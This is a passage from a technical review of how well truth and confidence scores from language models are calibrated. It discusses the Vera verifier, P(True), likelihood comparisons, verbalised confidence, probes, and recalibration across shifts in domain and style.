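Base rates are a likely cause, because 79 per cent of statements in the SKD set and 72 per cent in the Rainier set are true, while the weighted binary loss pulls Vera's scores towards the values that would be right if half were true. Suppose Vera is calibrated on an even mixture of true and false statements, and that the scores for each kind have the same distribution in these sets as in that mixture. A score of 0.5 would then correspond to a 0.79 probability of being true in the SKD set and 0.72 in the Rainier set. A score of 0.3 would correspond to 0.62 and 0.52, so statements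 that Vera labels false at that score would be true more often than not.

This is again an inference, and the SKD set may not fit it. Liu and colleagues trained Vera on 7,980 other statements from the same source, so it could have learned that statements of this kind are usually true. Vera was not trained on Rainier's statements. They are therefore the closest of the three sets to what a user would ask Vera to score, which is output from a generator not used in its training, but there are only 591 of them.

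Liu and colleagues observe that a logit of zero is generally close to the best threshold for separating true statements from false ones, so they don't fit a separate threshold. Equal weighting in training and roughly equal numbers of true and false statements in the benchmarks would produce this result. For a population like the SKD set, under the same assumptions as before, the most accurate threshold would be a logit of about −1.3, or a score of 0.21.

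### The model card and the stated limits

Most people who download Vera will learn about its scores from the *Model Card for Vera* on Hugging Face, the page that accompanies the model's files. According to the card, the score is calibrated and so "can be interpreted as Vera's confidence that the statement is correct". The card does not mention a population, a base rate or a size of error.

The sample code on the card divides the logit by the temperature. It reads the temperature from the model's word-embedding table, where Vera's developers stored it in rows along with the weights of the output layer. Someone who wrote their own code and left out the division would get the uncorrected, overconfident scores without an error message.

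The paper's own account of Vera's limits is more cautious than the card's sentence about confidence:

- Passages set in fictional worlds are out of scope, as encyclopedic facts are.
- Liu and colleagues neither trained nor tested it on moral questions, so they describe its ability there as unknown.
- It has no training on very long or compositional statements. Training cut off each statement at 128 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.
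- It is not very robust to paraphrases and negations, a weakness that its scores for paired statements make visible.

Vera scores such inputs anyway, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding a "scope guard", a separate check on whether an input is a commonsense statement. Without one, the calibration results don't cover every input Vera might receive, because the tests included only inputs already selected as suitable.

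One version of the paper says users should take extra care with real-world decisions. Another, which adds GPT-4 to the comparisons, says Vera is not designed for such decisions. The card also warns against using it for critical ones. This advice is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "calibrated", since the main reason to want a probability instead of a ranking is to weigh decisions. The reported ECE supports a narrower claim, that for short commonsense statements like those in the benchmarks, about half of them true, Vera's scores were on average within a few points of the observed frequencies.

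### Accuracy in 2023

When Liu and colleagues presented Vera at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, it had the best average accuracy of the models they compared. On benchmarks used in training, it scored 85.5 per cent, compared with 79.5 for Flan-T5, the next best model, and 72.4 for GPT-4. Much of its lead over GPT-4 was due to the test format, and these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

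GPT-4's interface did not provide logits, so Liu and colleagues gave each statement a score of 1 if the answer was "Yes" and 0 if it was "No", plus a little random noise to break ties. If GPT-4 accepted two answers to the same multiple-choice question, the noise chose between them. Liu and colleagues warn that this may understate its performance. On true-or-false statements, where ties don't matter, GPT-4 was ahead on all four benchmarks:

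| Benchmark | Vera | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 68.6% | 81% |
| Spatial Commonsense | 93.4% | 100% |
| StrategyQA | 65.1% | 70% |
| CREAK | 85.2% | 91% |

GPT-4's round figures suggest that it was tested on samples of about 100 statements. With samples that small, the gap on StrategyQA could be due to chance, but the gap on CommonsenseQA 2.0 is too large for that.

Liu and colleagues also trained a second model on the same multiple-choice data, but gave it all the answer choices together. It beat Vera, which scores each statement separately, by 1.5 percentage points on the benchmarks used in training. They suggest that having the alternatives allows a model to compare them. A verifier has to score each statement on an absolute scale without that comparison, which is also why its score might be read as a probability.

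### Trained verifiers since Vera

*Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to Vera. It comes from a different group and has no published calibration result. The method uses the same 5-billion-parameter encoder and keeps the binary and contrastive losses, but drops the multi-class loss. To make false statements, it finds the words that contribute most to a prediction and replaces them with similar words. To make the matching true examples, it passes the original statement through the model with some connections randomly switched off.

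Average accuracy on nine datasets was 87.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 for Vera. Liu, Feng and colleagues describe the score as the model's level of certainty, but they evaluate it only by accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Their training method gives some reason to check calibration separately. Replacing a word with a similar one can leave a statement true, and labelling such statements false would teach the model to score some true statements too low.

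Other recent work on plausibility has also focused on ranking. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) includes Vera as a baseline in a comparison where language models rank candidates by plausibility. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) describes systems that rate how plausible a particular sense of a word is in a short story. The best system, a prompted language model with explicit decision rules, beat the models fine-tuned for the task. It reached a rank correlation of 0.73 with the reference ratings and an accuracy of 79 per cent. Most of the remaining errors were on stories with mixed evidence, especially where the reference rating was near the middle of the scale or the raters disagreed. The exact value of a plausibility score also matters most in these cases.

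Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained models on graded probabilities instead of true-or-false labels. They argue that datasets with only true-or-false labels make it difficult to train and evaluate calibration. Their models estimate the probability of a proposition given a short context, whereas Vera takes a self-contained statement as input.

The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and has a special token for each. Its estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probability it assigns to each token:

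ŷ = Σ f(b_j) × p(t_j | x)

where f(b_j) is the value of bin j, and p(t_j | x) is the probability of its token for input x. If the model puts 0.6 of its probability on a bin with value 0.65 and 0.4 on one with value 0.75, the estimate is 0.69. This allows finer gradations than stated confidence, which tends to stick to a few common numbers such as 10 or 75 per cent.

Few datasets contain graded labels, so Wang and colleagues had several language models estimate each proposition's probability and give their reasoning. When the estimates disagreed, another language model rated the reasoning, and these ratings determined each estimate's weight. For pairs of propositions, a further loss penalises the model unless the more probable one scores higher by some margin. Like Vera's multi-class loss, it depends only on differences, so adding the same amount to both estimates leaves it unchanged. The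 model therefore has to learn the level of its scores from the graded labels. Many of these are language models' estimates, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge are inaccurate and biased. Their tests compare the trained model's estimates with human and model labels, check rankings, and use the estimates in structured reasoning. Good results on these tests would not show that 70 per cent of propositions scored 0.7 are true.

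The evidence of calibration is more direct for verifiers of other kinds of input. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a verifier that rates solutions to problems on a scale up to 10. Before training, the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, gave most solutions a 10 whether or not they were correct, and about half the solutions at each rating were correct. The trained verifier used more of the scale, and the share of correct solutions at each rating was much closer to what the rating implied. This is the pattern a reliability diagram should show, but the result is for solutions to problems rather than single statements.

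*R2VC* (2026), a system that checks claims against retrieved evidence, goes further in separating verification from calibration. Its developers say that the verifier's score is a useful internal signal but not a calibrated probability. A second model estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. Its inputs include the verifier's score, the share of candidate answers that agree on the label, the number of evidence passages and the length of the explanation. Because it uses more than the score, it could in principle give different probabilities to two claims with the same verifier score, which temperature scaling can't do. *R2VC* reports Brier scores and ECE for its own runs on two fact-checking datasets, but it doesn't compare them with its baselines because the papers behind those baselines reported no calibration figures.

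## Head-to-head tests of truth scores read from language models

Vera learned its score from millions of labelled statements. P(True), text likelihoods and verbalised confidence come from general language models not trained as verifiers, so there is less reason to expect them to be calibrated. Several research groups have compared these scores on the same items, some of which are free-standing statements, though many are forecasts or answers to questions.

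### P(True) in 2022 and 2023

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested P(True) on Anthropic's models. Each prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) was the probability the model gave to option A at the end of the prompt. The items were question-answer pairs rather than statements, but each pair has a true-or-false label, as a statement does.

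One test used multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. It paired each question separately with the correct answer and with one wrong answer chosen at random, so half the items were true. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Calibration improved with model size.

Models were worse at judging their own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between those it accepts and those it rejects. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of any size to judge.

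Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models fine-tuned with human feedback, the kind that most people use. These models appeared very miscalibrated, which they attributed to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on the responses that earn the most reward. A temperature of 2.5, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.86 and a score of 0.90 into 0.71, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not fix.

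A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that such models were often better calibrated when they stated a probability in words. The table gives the ECE for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
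|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| P(True) after temperature scaling | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.471 |
| Verbalised confidence, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Verbalised confidence, best of four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Temperature scaling barely changed P(True) here, in contrast to the 2022 result. This may be because of how Tian and colleagues measured P(True). They had no access to the model's token probabilities, so they asked the same question ten times and used the share of "True" replies as the score. If all ten replies agree, the score is exactly 0 or 1, and temperature scaling cannot change it.

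Both studies tested models that are now outdated. Neither they nor later comparisons have settled whether a model's probabilities or its words make the better score.

### Comparing likelihoods in eight languages

The October 2026 study by Srey and colleagues is the most direct test on free-standing statements. It used 48,680 true and false statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts, with about 6,085 in each of eight languages. Every statement appeared in all eight languages. The study tested 24 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and half were instruction-tuned versions of the other half.

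Their own score, the likelihood comparison, used five pairs of phrases, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and the same phrase with "false". Write q₁ₖ and q₀ₖ for the claim's two likelihoods under pair k, L for its number of tokens, and π for the base rate. The score is

s = σ( (1/5) Σₖ (1/L) ln(q₁ₖ / q₀ₖ) + ln(π / (1 − π)) )

This is Bayes' rule, except that it averages over phrasings and divides by L. In the main test, half the statements were true, so the last term was zero.

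Srey and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why a ratio might be better calibrated than a single likelihood. Suppose the model's two log-likelihoods differ from the correct ones by errors with equal means, the same standard deviation d and a correlation of ρ. Before the division by L, the logit of the score is then wrong by the difference between the errors. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the root-mean-square calibration error is at most

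(d / (2√2)) × √(1 − ρ)

With d = 2, the bound is 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.07 for a correlation of 0.99. The errors could well be correlated because the same model scores the same words twice, but measuring the errors requires knowing the correct likelihoods.

The table shows averages over the eight languages, with ECE calculated in ten equal-width bins. Normalised P(True) is the two-answer variant. Maximum sequence probability measures the model's general uncertainty without asking it about truth. The last row was calculated for comparison.

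| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.129 | 0.264 | 0.567 |
| Likelihood comparison | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |
| Constant score of 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The likelihood comparison had the lowest ECE of the tested methods and ranked statements about as well as normalised P(True). It was also the only method with a better average Brier score than always predicting 0.5, and it was only slightly better. Its lead in ECE came mostly from Hindi and Thai. In the other six languages, maximum sequence probability had a lower ECE than the likelihood comparison, although it ranked statements only a little better than chance.

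### Why the ECE was lowest in Hindi

The likelihood comparison had a much lower ECE in Hindi than in English (0.060 against 0.158), although it was much worse at separating true statements from false ones in Hindi (AUROC 0.58 against 0.78). Srey and colleagues attribute the low Hindi ECE partly to the scores falling within a narrow range, and point out that the Hindi Brier score was close to 0.25, the score a constant prediction would get.

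Dividing by L is probably a large part of why the scores are squeezed toward 0.5. Suppose a claim of 12 tokens is 20 times as likely after the factual phrase as after the non-factual one. With a base rate of one half, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.95. Dividing the natural logarithm of 20 by 12 before applying the sigmoid gives 0.56.

If nearly all scores are close to 0.5, the ECE is roughly the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, minus 0.5. If the scores of true and false statements are also normally distributed with equal spread, and 0.5 is the best threshold, the English AUROC of 0.78 implies an accuracy of about 71 per cent and the Hindi AUROC of 0.58 about 56 per cent. The ECE would then be up to 0.21 in English and 0.06 in Hindi, which is not far from what Srey and colleagues measured. This would mean that the English scores are underconfident, and that the Hindi scores look calibrated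 because the model has so little information that 0.5 is about right. The English Brier score of 0.231 is consistent with this explanation, since calibrated scores with the same AUROC would get about 0.19 under the same assumption of normality.

With this method, then, the ECE can be low precisely because the scores barely separate true from false.

Srey and colleagues' base-rate test, which varied the share of false statements from 10 to 90 per cent, supports the same conclusion. When they kept the base rate in the formula at one half, the ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes, which equals the gap between the assumed base rate of 0.5 and the true rate of 0.1 or 0.9. Using the correct base rate cut the ECE to as little as 0.04. The correction helped in practice, but a constant score equal to the base rate would have had an ECE of zero.

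### What the averages hide

The likelihood comparison and normalised P(True) have nearly the same average AUROC across three quite different set-ups. A base model is trained only to predict text, and a chat template is the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

| Set-up | Normalised P(True): ECE | AUROC | Likelihood comparison: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 0.182 | 0.782 | 0.140 | 0.736 |
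| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 0.197 | 0.751 | 0.117 | 0.678 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 0.239 | 0.550 | 0.088 | 0.652 |

Normalised P(True) ranked statements better than the likelihood comparison in plain text, but it fell almost to chance with the chat template, while the likelihood comparison's ranking worsened less. The likelihood comparison's ECE improved down the table as its AUROC got worse, the same pattern as between English and Hindi. For base models, the two methods had practically the same Brier score (0.240 and 0.241), so someone with access to a base model has little reason to prefer the likelihood comparison.

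Some of the ECE for normalised P(True) may also come from a misplaced threshold, which a bias-only shift could correct. Srey and colleagues compared the scores without fitting any correction on labels.

Most of the gain over a single likelihood came from taking the ratio, which raised the AUROC to 0.689 from 0.631 for the likelihood after the factual phrases alone. Using five pairs of phrases instead of one added less than 0.02.

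The ECE figures for five other baselines are much less meaningful because energy, two kinds of entropy, negative log-likelihood and perplexity don't produce numbers between 0 and 1. Srey and colleagues rescaled each one linearly to run from 0 to 1, so a single statement with an extreme score can push all the others towards one end. Negative log-likelihood and perplexity had the same average AUROC, 0.644, but ECEs of 0.299 and 0.477 respectively. Choosing the scale on a separate fifth of the English data changed the average ECE of the five baselines only from 0.275 to 0.266. This rules out the concern that the scaling had used the test data, but the rescaled scores still aren't probabilities.

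### Verbalised confidence against other scores

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* includes verbalised confidence, which Srey and colleagues left out. It also uses free-standing claims, taken from three fact-checking datasets. The score is the chance that the model's verdict on the claim is right, not the chance that the claim is true.

The proposed alternative combines two numbers, certainty and consistency. Certainty is the gap between the probabilities of a "True" and a "False" verdict. For consistency, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and a second model measures how much the explanations contradict each other. Less contradiction means higher consistency.

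The combined score had a lower ECE than verbalised confidence for every model and dataset tested. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the ECE was 0.129 with the combined score and 0.235 with verbalised confidence. For GPT-4o mini on HoVer, where checking a claim requires several facts, the figures were 0.208 and 0.394.

Part of this advantage could come from the scale. If a model gives 0.75 to "True" and 0.25 to "False", its certainty is 0.5, although a calibrated model would be right 75 per cent of the time. When models are overconfident, a scale that runs low will look better calibrated than one that runs high. An ECE between 0.13 and 0.21 is also too large to treat the score as a probability.

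The overconfidence is severe in recent reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three such models, and fewer than 5 per cent of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, had an accuracy of 59 per cent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 on eight mathematics benchmarks. On eight benchmarks of general questions, its accuracy was 45 per cent and its ECE was 0.47. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, average confidence was about 0.94 on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.92 on the general ones, so it fell much less than accuracy did.

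Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on more varied confidence values. The target for each answer was halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's label of 0 or 1. On the general questions, which differed from the training data, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration raised AUROC to 0.71 and lowered ECE to 0.18.

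### Probes on forecasts and mathematics

A probe's score does not depend on the words the model chooses. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with verbalised confidence on forecasts of news events. The labels record whether the model's own forecasts turned out to be correct, so the comparison does not cover free-standing statements whose labels are known at the time of scoring.

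| Model | Probe: ECE | Verbalised: ECE | Probe: AUROC | Verbalised: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained for forecasting, the two scores ranked forecasts equally well but differed in level. The model's stated confidence was too high. Forecasts it gave a confidence of 0.93 were correct 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44 per cent. For the GLM models, the probes also seemed to rank forecasts better. However, some reasoning text revealed the answer or the probability before the end. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the ranking advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer clearly different from zero.

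Calibration also depended on the kind of probe, so it isn't a property of the activations alone. On Eternis-Forecaster, probes that took a weighted average of the activations across the text ranked forecasts well but stayed overconfident. Probes that also used how the activations vary together ranked forecasts equally well and were much better calibrated.

A more basic problem is that Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes but left the verbalised confidence uncorrected. The two scores from Eternis-Forecaster had the same AUROC, so recalibrating the verbalised one on the same outcomes might have closed most of the gap in ECE.

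A separate test on 580 answers to competition mathematics problems gives some support to this. Sarfati and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence, then recalibrated its stated confidence with isotonic regression. The recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, against 0.143 for a probe. The probe ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for the next best method, a confidence computed from the token probabilities of the whole response. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe both ranked answers best and had the lowest ECE, at 0.083 against 0.270 for the best alternative.

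### Claims taken from long answers

Verifiers often score claims that a program has extracted from a longer text. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, asked five models for 500 biographies and for facts on 400 topics in science and geography. A language model split the answers into single claims and labelled each one by comparing it with Wikipedia. A second language model agreed with about nine in ten of the labels it rechecked.

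The simplest scorer that did well uses entailment. It generates ten more answers to the same prompt, has a small model estimate the probability that each one implies the claim, and averages the ten estimates. The average measures how consistently the original model repeats the claim, which is related to whether the claim is true, but a model can also repeat a mistake.

Entailment ranked claims better than verbalised confidence for all five models on both datasets, by between 0.04 and 0.17 in AUROC. There was no such agreement on ECE:

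| Model | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: verbalised | Science and geography: entailment | Science and geography: verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Llama 4 Maverick had the best ECE in the table, 0.06, but its AUROC was only 0.63 and its Brier score was 0.19. About 73 per cent of its claims were true, so scoring every claim 0.73 would also have given a Brier score of about 0.19. On the science and geography claims, neither entailment nor verbalised confidence clearly beat a constant score like this for any of the five models.

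PageRank is the extreme case of a score that ranks claims well but whose values are useless as probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues applied it to a network that links each claim to the sampled answers that imply it. On biographies, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.77, better than verbalised confidence for every model, but its ECE was between 0.63 and 0.78. PageRank values sum to 1 across the network, and a typical network has roughly 75 claims and ten answers, so the average value is about 0.01. The ECE is therefore nearly the same as the share of claims that are true. Recalibration would remove most of this error because the order of the scores is sound.

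### Which rankings recur

In the 2026 comparisons that report verbalised confidence alongside a probe or entailment score, verbalised confidence ranked items clearly worse in most of them, tied on one forecasting model, and was never clearly better. This pattern holds across forecasts, mathematics answers and claims from long texts, which makes it the most dependable result here, but nobody has run the same comparison on commonsense statements like Vera's.

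Rankings by ECE are much less stable. Entailment beat verbalised confidence for the Gemini models but lost to it for GPT-4o. A probe beat verbalised confidence before recalibration but narrowly lost to it afterwards, on different items. The likelihood comparison had the lowest average ECE in its study but lost to maximum sequence probability in six of the eight languages. Verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than P(True) in 2023, but a score built partly on the same token probabilities did better in the 2026 fact-checking study. The models, items and exact scores differed, so this is not a true reversal, but it does not support a general rule either way.

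ECE figures are not comparable between studies because the share of true statements differs. Half the statements were true in the multilingual test, between 65 and 79 per cent of the claims were true in the long answers, and about 37 per cent of Eternis-Forecaster's forecasts were correct. A score that tends to be high will look well calibrated on the long answers and overconfident on the forecasts, even if it is equally informative about both.

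A fairer test would recalibrate every method on the same labelled statements and then compare Brier scores on new ones. Tian and colleagues came close in 2023 by fitting a temperature to each score, and verbalised confidence still beat P(True). Most later studies compared raw scores, or compared a probe trained on labels with a score that used none. AUROC is therefore the more useful metric in these tables for choosing a method today, because a few hundred labels can correct scores that are systematically too high or too low, but can't make a score rank true statements above false ones if it doesn't already.

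## Experiments that change the kind of statement

A correction fitted on one set of labelled statements may not hold for statements unlike them. Vera's results on new benchmarks test this only partly, because the share of true statements was still about half and all the statements were short commonsense sentences. Several experiments from 2026 change more about the statements, mostly using scores from probes or confidence that language models state in words.

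### What can change

The simplest change affects only the base rate, and the base-rate formula can correct for it. A change of topic can also be easy to repair. For example, the verifier discussed earlier gave a score of 0.7 to both physical statements (90 per cent true) and social statements (50 per cent true). If four in five new statements are social, 58 per cent of those scored 0.7 will be true (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5). The user can calculate this by giving the old social labels more weight (importance weighting), provided the old sample includes every topic in the new population.

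Both repairs usually fail when the statements are written in a new style or the false ones are made in a new way. The scores of true and false statements may shift even if the base rate does not, and the old sample contains no statements of the new kind to reweight.

The relation between a statement's features and its truth can also change. If correct answers are longer than wrong ones in the training data, a verifier may learn to score long answers highly. On a dataset where the wrong answers are longer, few of the answers it scores highly would be correct.

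*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that unlabelled statements alone can't guarantee a successful recalibration. Suppose a verifier gives every new statement the same score. Without labels, we can't tell whether a quarter or three quarters of the statements are true, and any replacement score is off by at least 0.25 in one of those cases.

### How well the repairs work

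Afrin and Shihab also tested the repairs on language models acting as judges, which stated a probability that another model's answer was correct. There were 40 answers from each of eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. They fitted each repair on 24 items from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. They did this for eight judges and all 56 ordered pairs of domains, making 448 transfers.

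The first experiments were simulations built from the judges' real scores. One simulation lowered the share of correct answers by 0.25 and changed nothing else. Correcting for the true base rate cut the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173, and correcting for a base rate estimated from unlabelled scores cut it to 0.214. Another simulation reversed the relation between score and correctness, and every method without new labels then had a Brier score of about 0.31.

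Real changes of domain were harder to repair. The Brier scores in this table follow from the average changes that Afrin and Shihab report, and the last row is for comparison.

| Correction | Labels from new domain | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling from old domain | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| The same, plus an estimated base rate | 0 | 0.437 | 49% |
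| Temperature scaling from old domain | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling on new domain | 16 | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on new domain | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |
| Constant score of 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | |

Correcting for the estimated base rate made results worse on average, so changing the domain changed more than the base rate (although an estimate from 16 unlabelled scores is also noisy). Importance weighting gave the same result as plain Platt scaling. A simple classifier could distinguish old questions from new ones almost perfectly by their wording, which means the old domain had no similar items to weight more heavily.

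A constant score of 0.5 does about as well here as correcting the scores with 16 labels. The judges were so overconfident that moving their scores toward 0.5 helped more than anything else, and temperature scaling needs to do no more than that. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most capable judge in the study, is better evidence for collecting new labels. Its uncorrected Brier score was 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on other domains raised it to 0.284, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target domain lowered it to 0.180.

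### The same medical facts in four styles

Those eight domains differ in many ways, so when transfer fails, it is unclear which difference caused the failure. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to change one thing at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote all 1,000 pairs in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet language. A question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical version and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in the casual one.

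Mishra and colleagues asked four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations at the end of the prompt, using only the textbook versions of 400 facts. They tested each probe on the other 100 facts in all four styles, so the topics and the base rate were the same for every style. The table gives averages over the four models.

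| Style | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The probes' AUROC fell by a little under 0.10 on average outside the textbook style. This figure somewhat favors the probes, because Mishra and colleagues used the test statements to pick the best layer for each style. When they picked the layer using only textbook statements, as someone without labels in the new styles would have to, AUROC fell by 0.160. P(True), which needs no training, had an AUROC drop of only 0.063 across styles and ranked answers about as well as the probe for the two larger models.

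The ranking also held up on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, at least for the larger models. AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller models. A language model wrote the claims that the probes judged, so only the questions came entirely from people.

The level of the scores varied much more across styles than their order did. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that best separated true from false statements was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual language. In every style, half the statements are true, so the base-rate formula would not correct these differences. The cut-offs are noisy because many raw scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, but with differences this large, a threshold chosen on textbook statements would work badly for other styles.

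The recalibration results rest on very little data. Mishra and colleagues split the 100 held-out facts in half, which left 100 statements for fitting each correction and 100 for testing it. With 100 statements spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance. The raw average of 0.341 is far above that, but the 0.135 after Platt scaling is not, so the results don't show how much real error was left. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, the usual threshold for good calibration, but in so small a test a perfectly calibrated score would usually exceed 0.05 too.

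Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling because it overfitted, which is plausible with 100 labels. However, it nearly matched Platt scaling on textbook statements and fell well behind only on the other styles. That would make sense if they fitted both corrections on textbook statements and then applied them to the other styles, which their description allows.

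### Other specialties and other exams

Changing the medical specialty had the smallest effect. Mishra and colleagues matched 351 of the facts to 15 specialties, trained probes on seven and tested them on the other eight. AUROC fell by an average of 0.031 over five random splits.

AUROC fell more on other exams, by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. The second drop left the probes at 0.561, not far above chance. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions as MedQA-style case descriptions, without changing the answers, made no difference. The effects of topic and style, even added together, are also too small to explain the drop. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues attribute the MedMCQA drop to how the examiners built the items, most plausibly to how they wrote the wrong answers.

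How Claude wrote the training statements may matter just as much. It tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten statements, compared with 0.52 on original MedMCQA items. Probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answers reached only 0.653, the same as the main probes' average on MMLU.

Mishra and colleagues argue that length can't affect their comparisons because the same procedure produced all the inputs. But the main MedMCQA test used the original wording. When Claude rewrote 100 of those items, including the answers, the probes' AUROC rose to 0.727. Much of the apparent difference between exams could therefore come from whether Claude or the examiners wrote the answers.

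Vera could also have learned the quirks of the few procedures that produced its false training statements. Its 85 per cent accuracy on CREAK, a benchmark it did not train on, suggests that it learned more than those quirks.

### Probes on new datasets and new tasks

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to cover a wider range of changes. Each probe predicts how well an answer or summary written by a language model agrees with a reference text. In the leave-one-out design, the training data came from a range of datasets that excluded the one used for testing. In the different-task designs, a probe tested on question answering had trained only on summaries, or the reverse. The number of training examples was always 1,800.

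They measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio. It describes how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as a user discards the least trusted ones. A perfect order scores 1, and a random order scores 0. These are the results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | Probe on middle layer | Probe on final layer | Maximum sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
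| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Maximum sequence probability, the baseline, comes directly from the language model and needs no training, so it is the same in every row. The middle-layer probe did better than the baseline on familiar data but worse in every other setting. The final-layer probe was nearly as good as the baseline on familiar data but worse than random in two of the four other settings, so testing only on familiar data would have missed this failure. On longer outputs, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less.

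The size of the drop depends partly on the grading method. The scores in the table above use an automatic measure of factual consistency, and by that measure the middle-layer probe kept 56 per cent of its original ratio after training on several datasets from a different task. With a language model as the grader, the probe kept 71 per cent.

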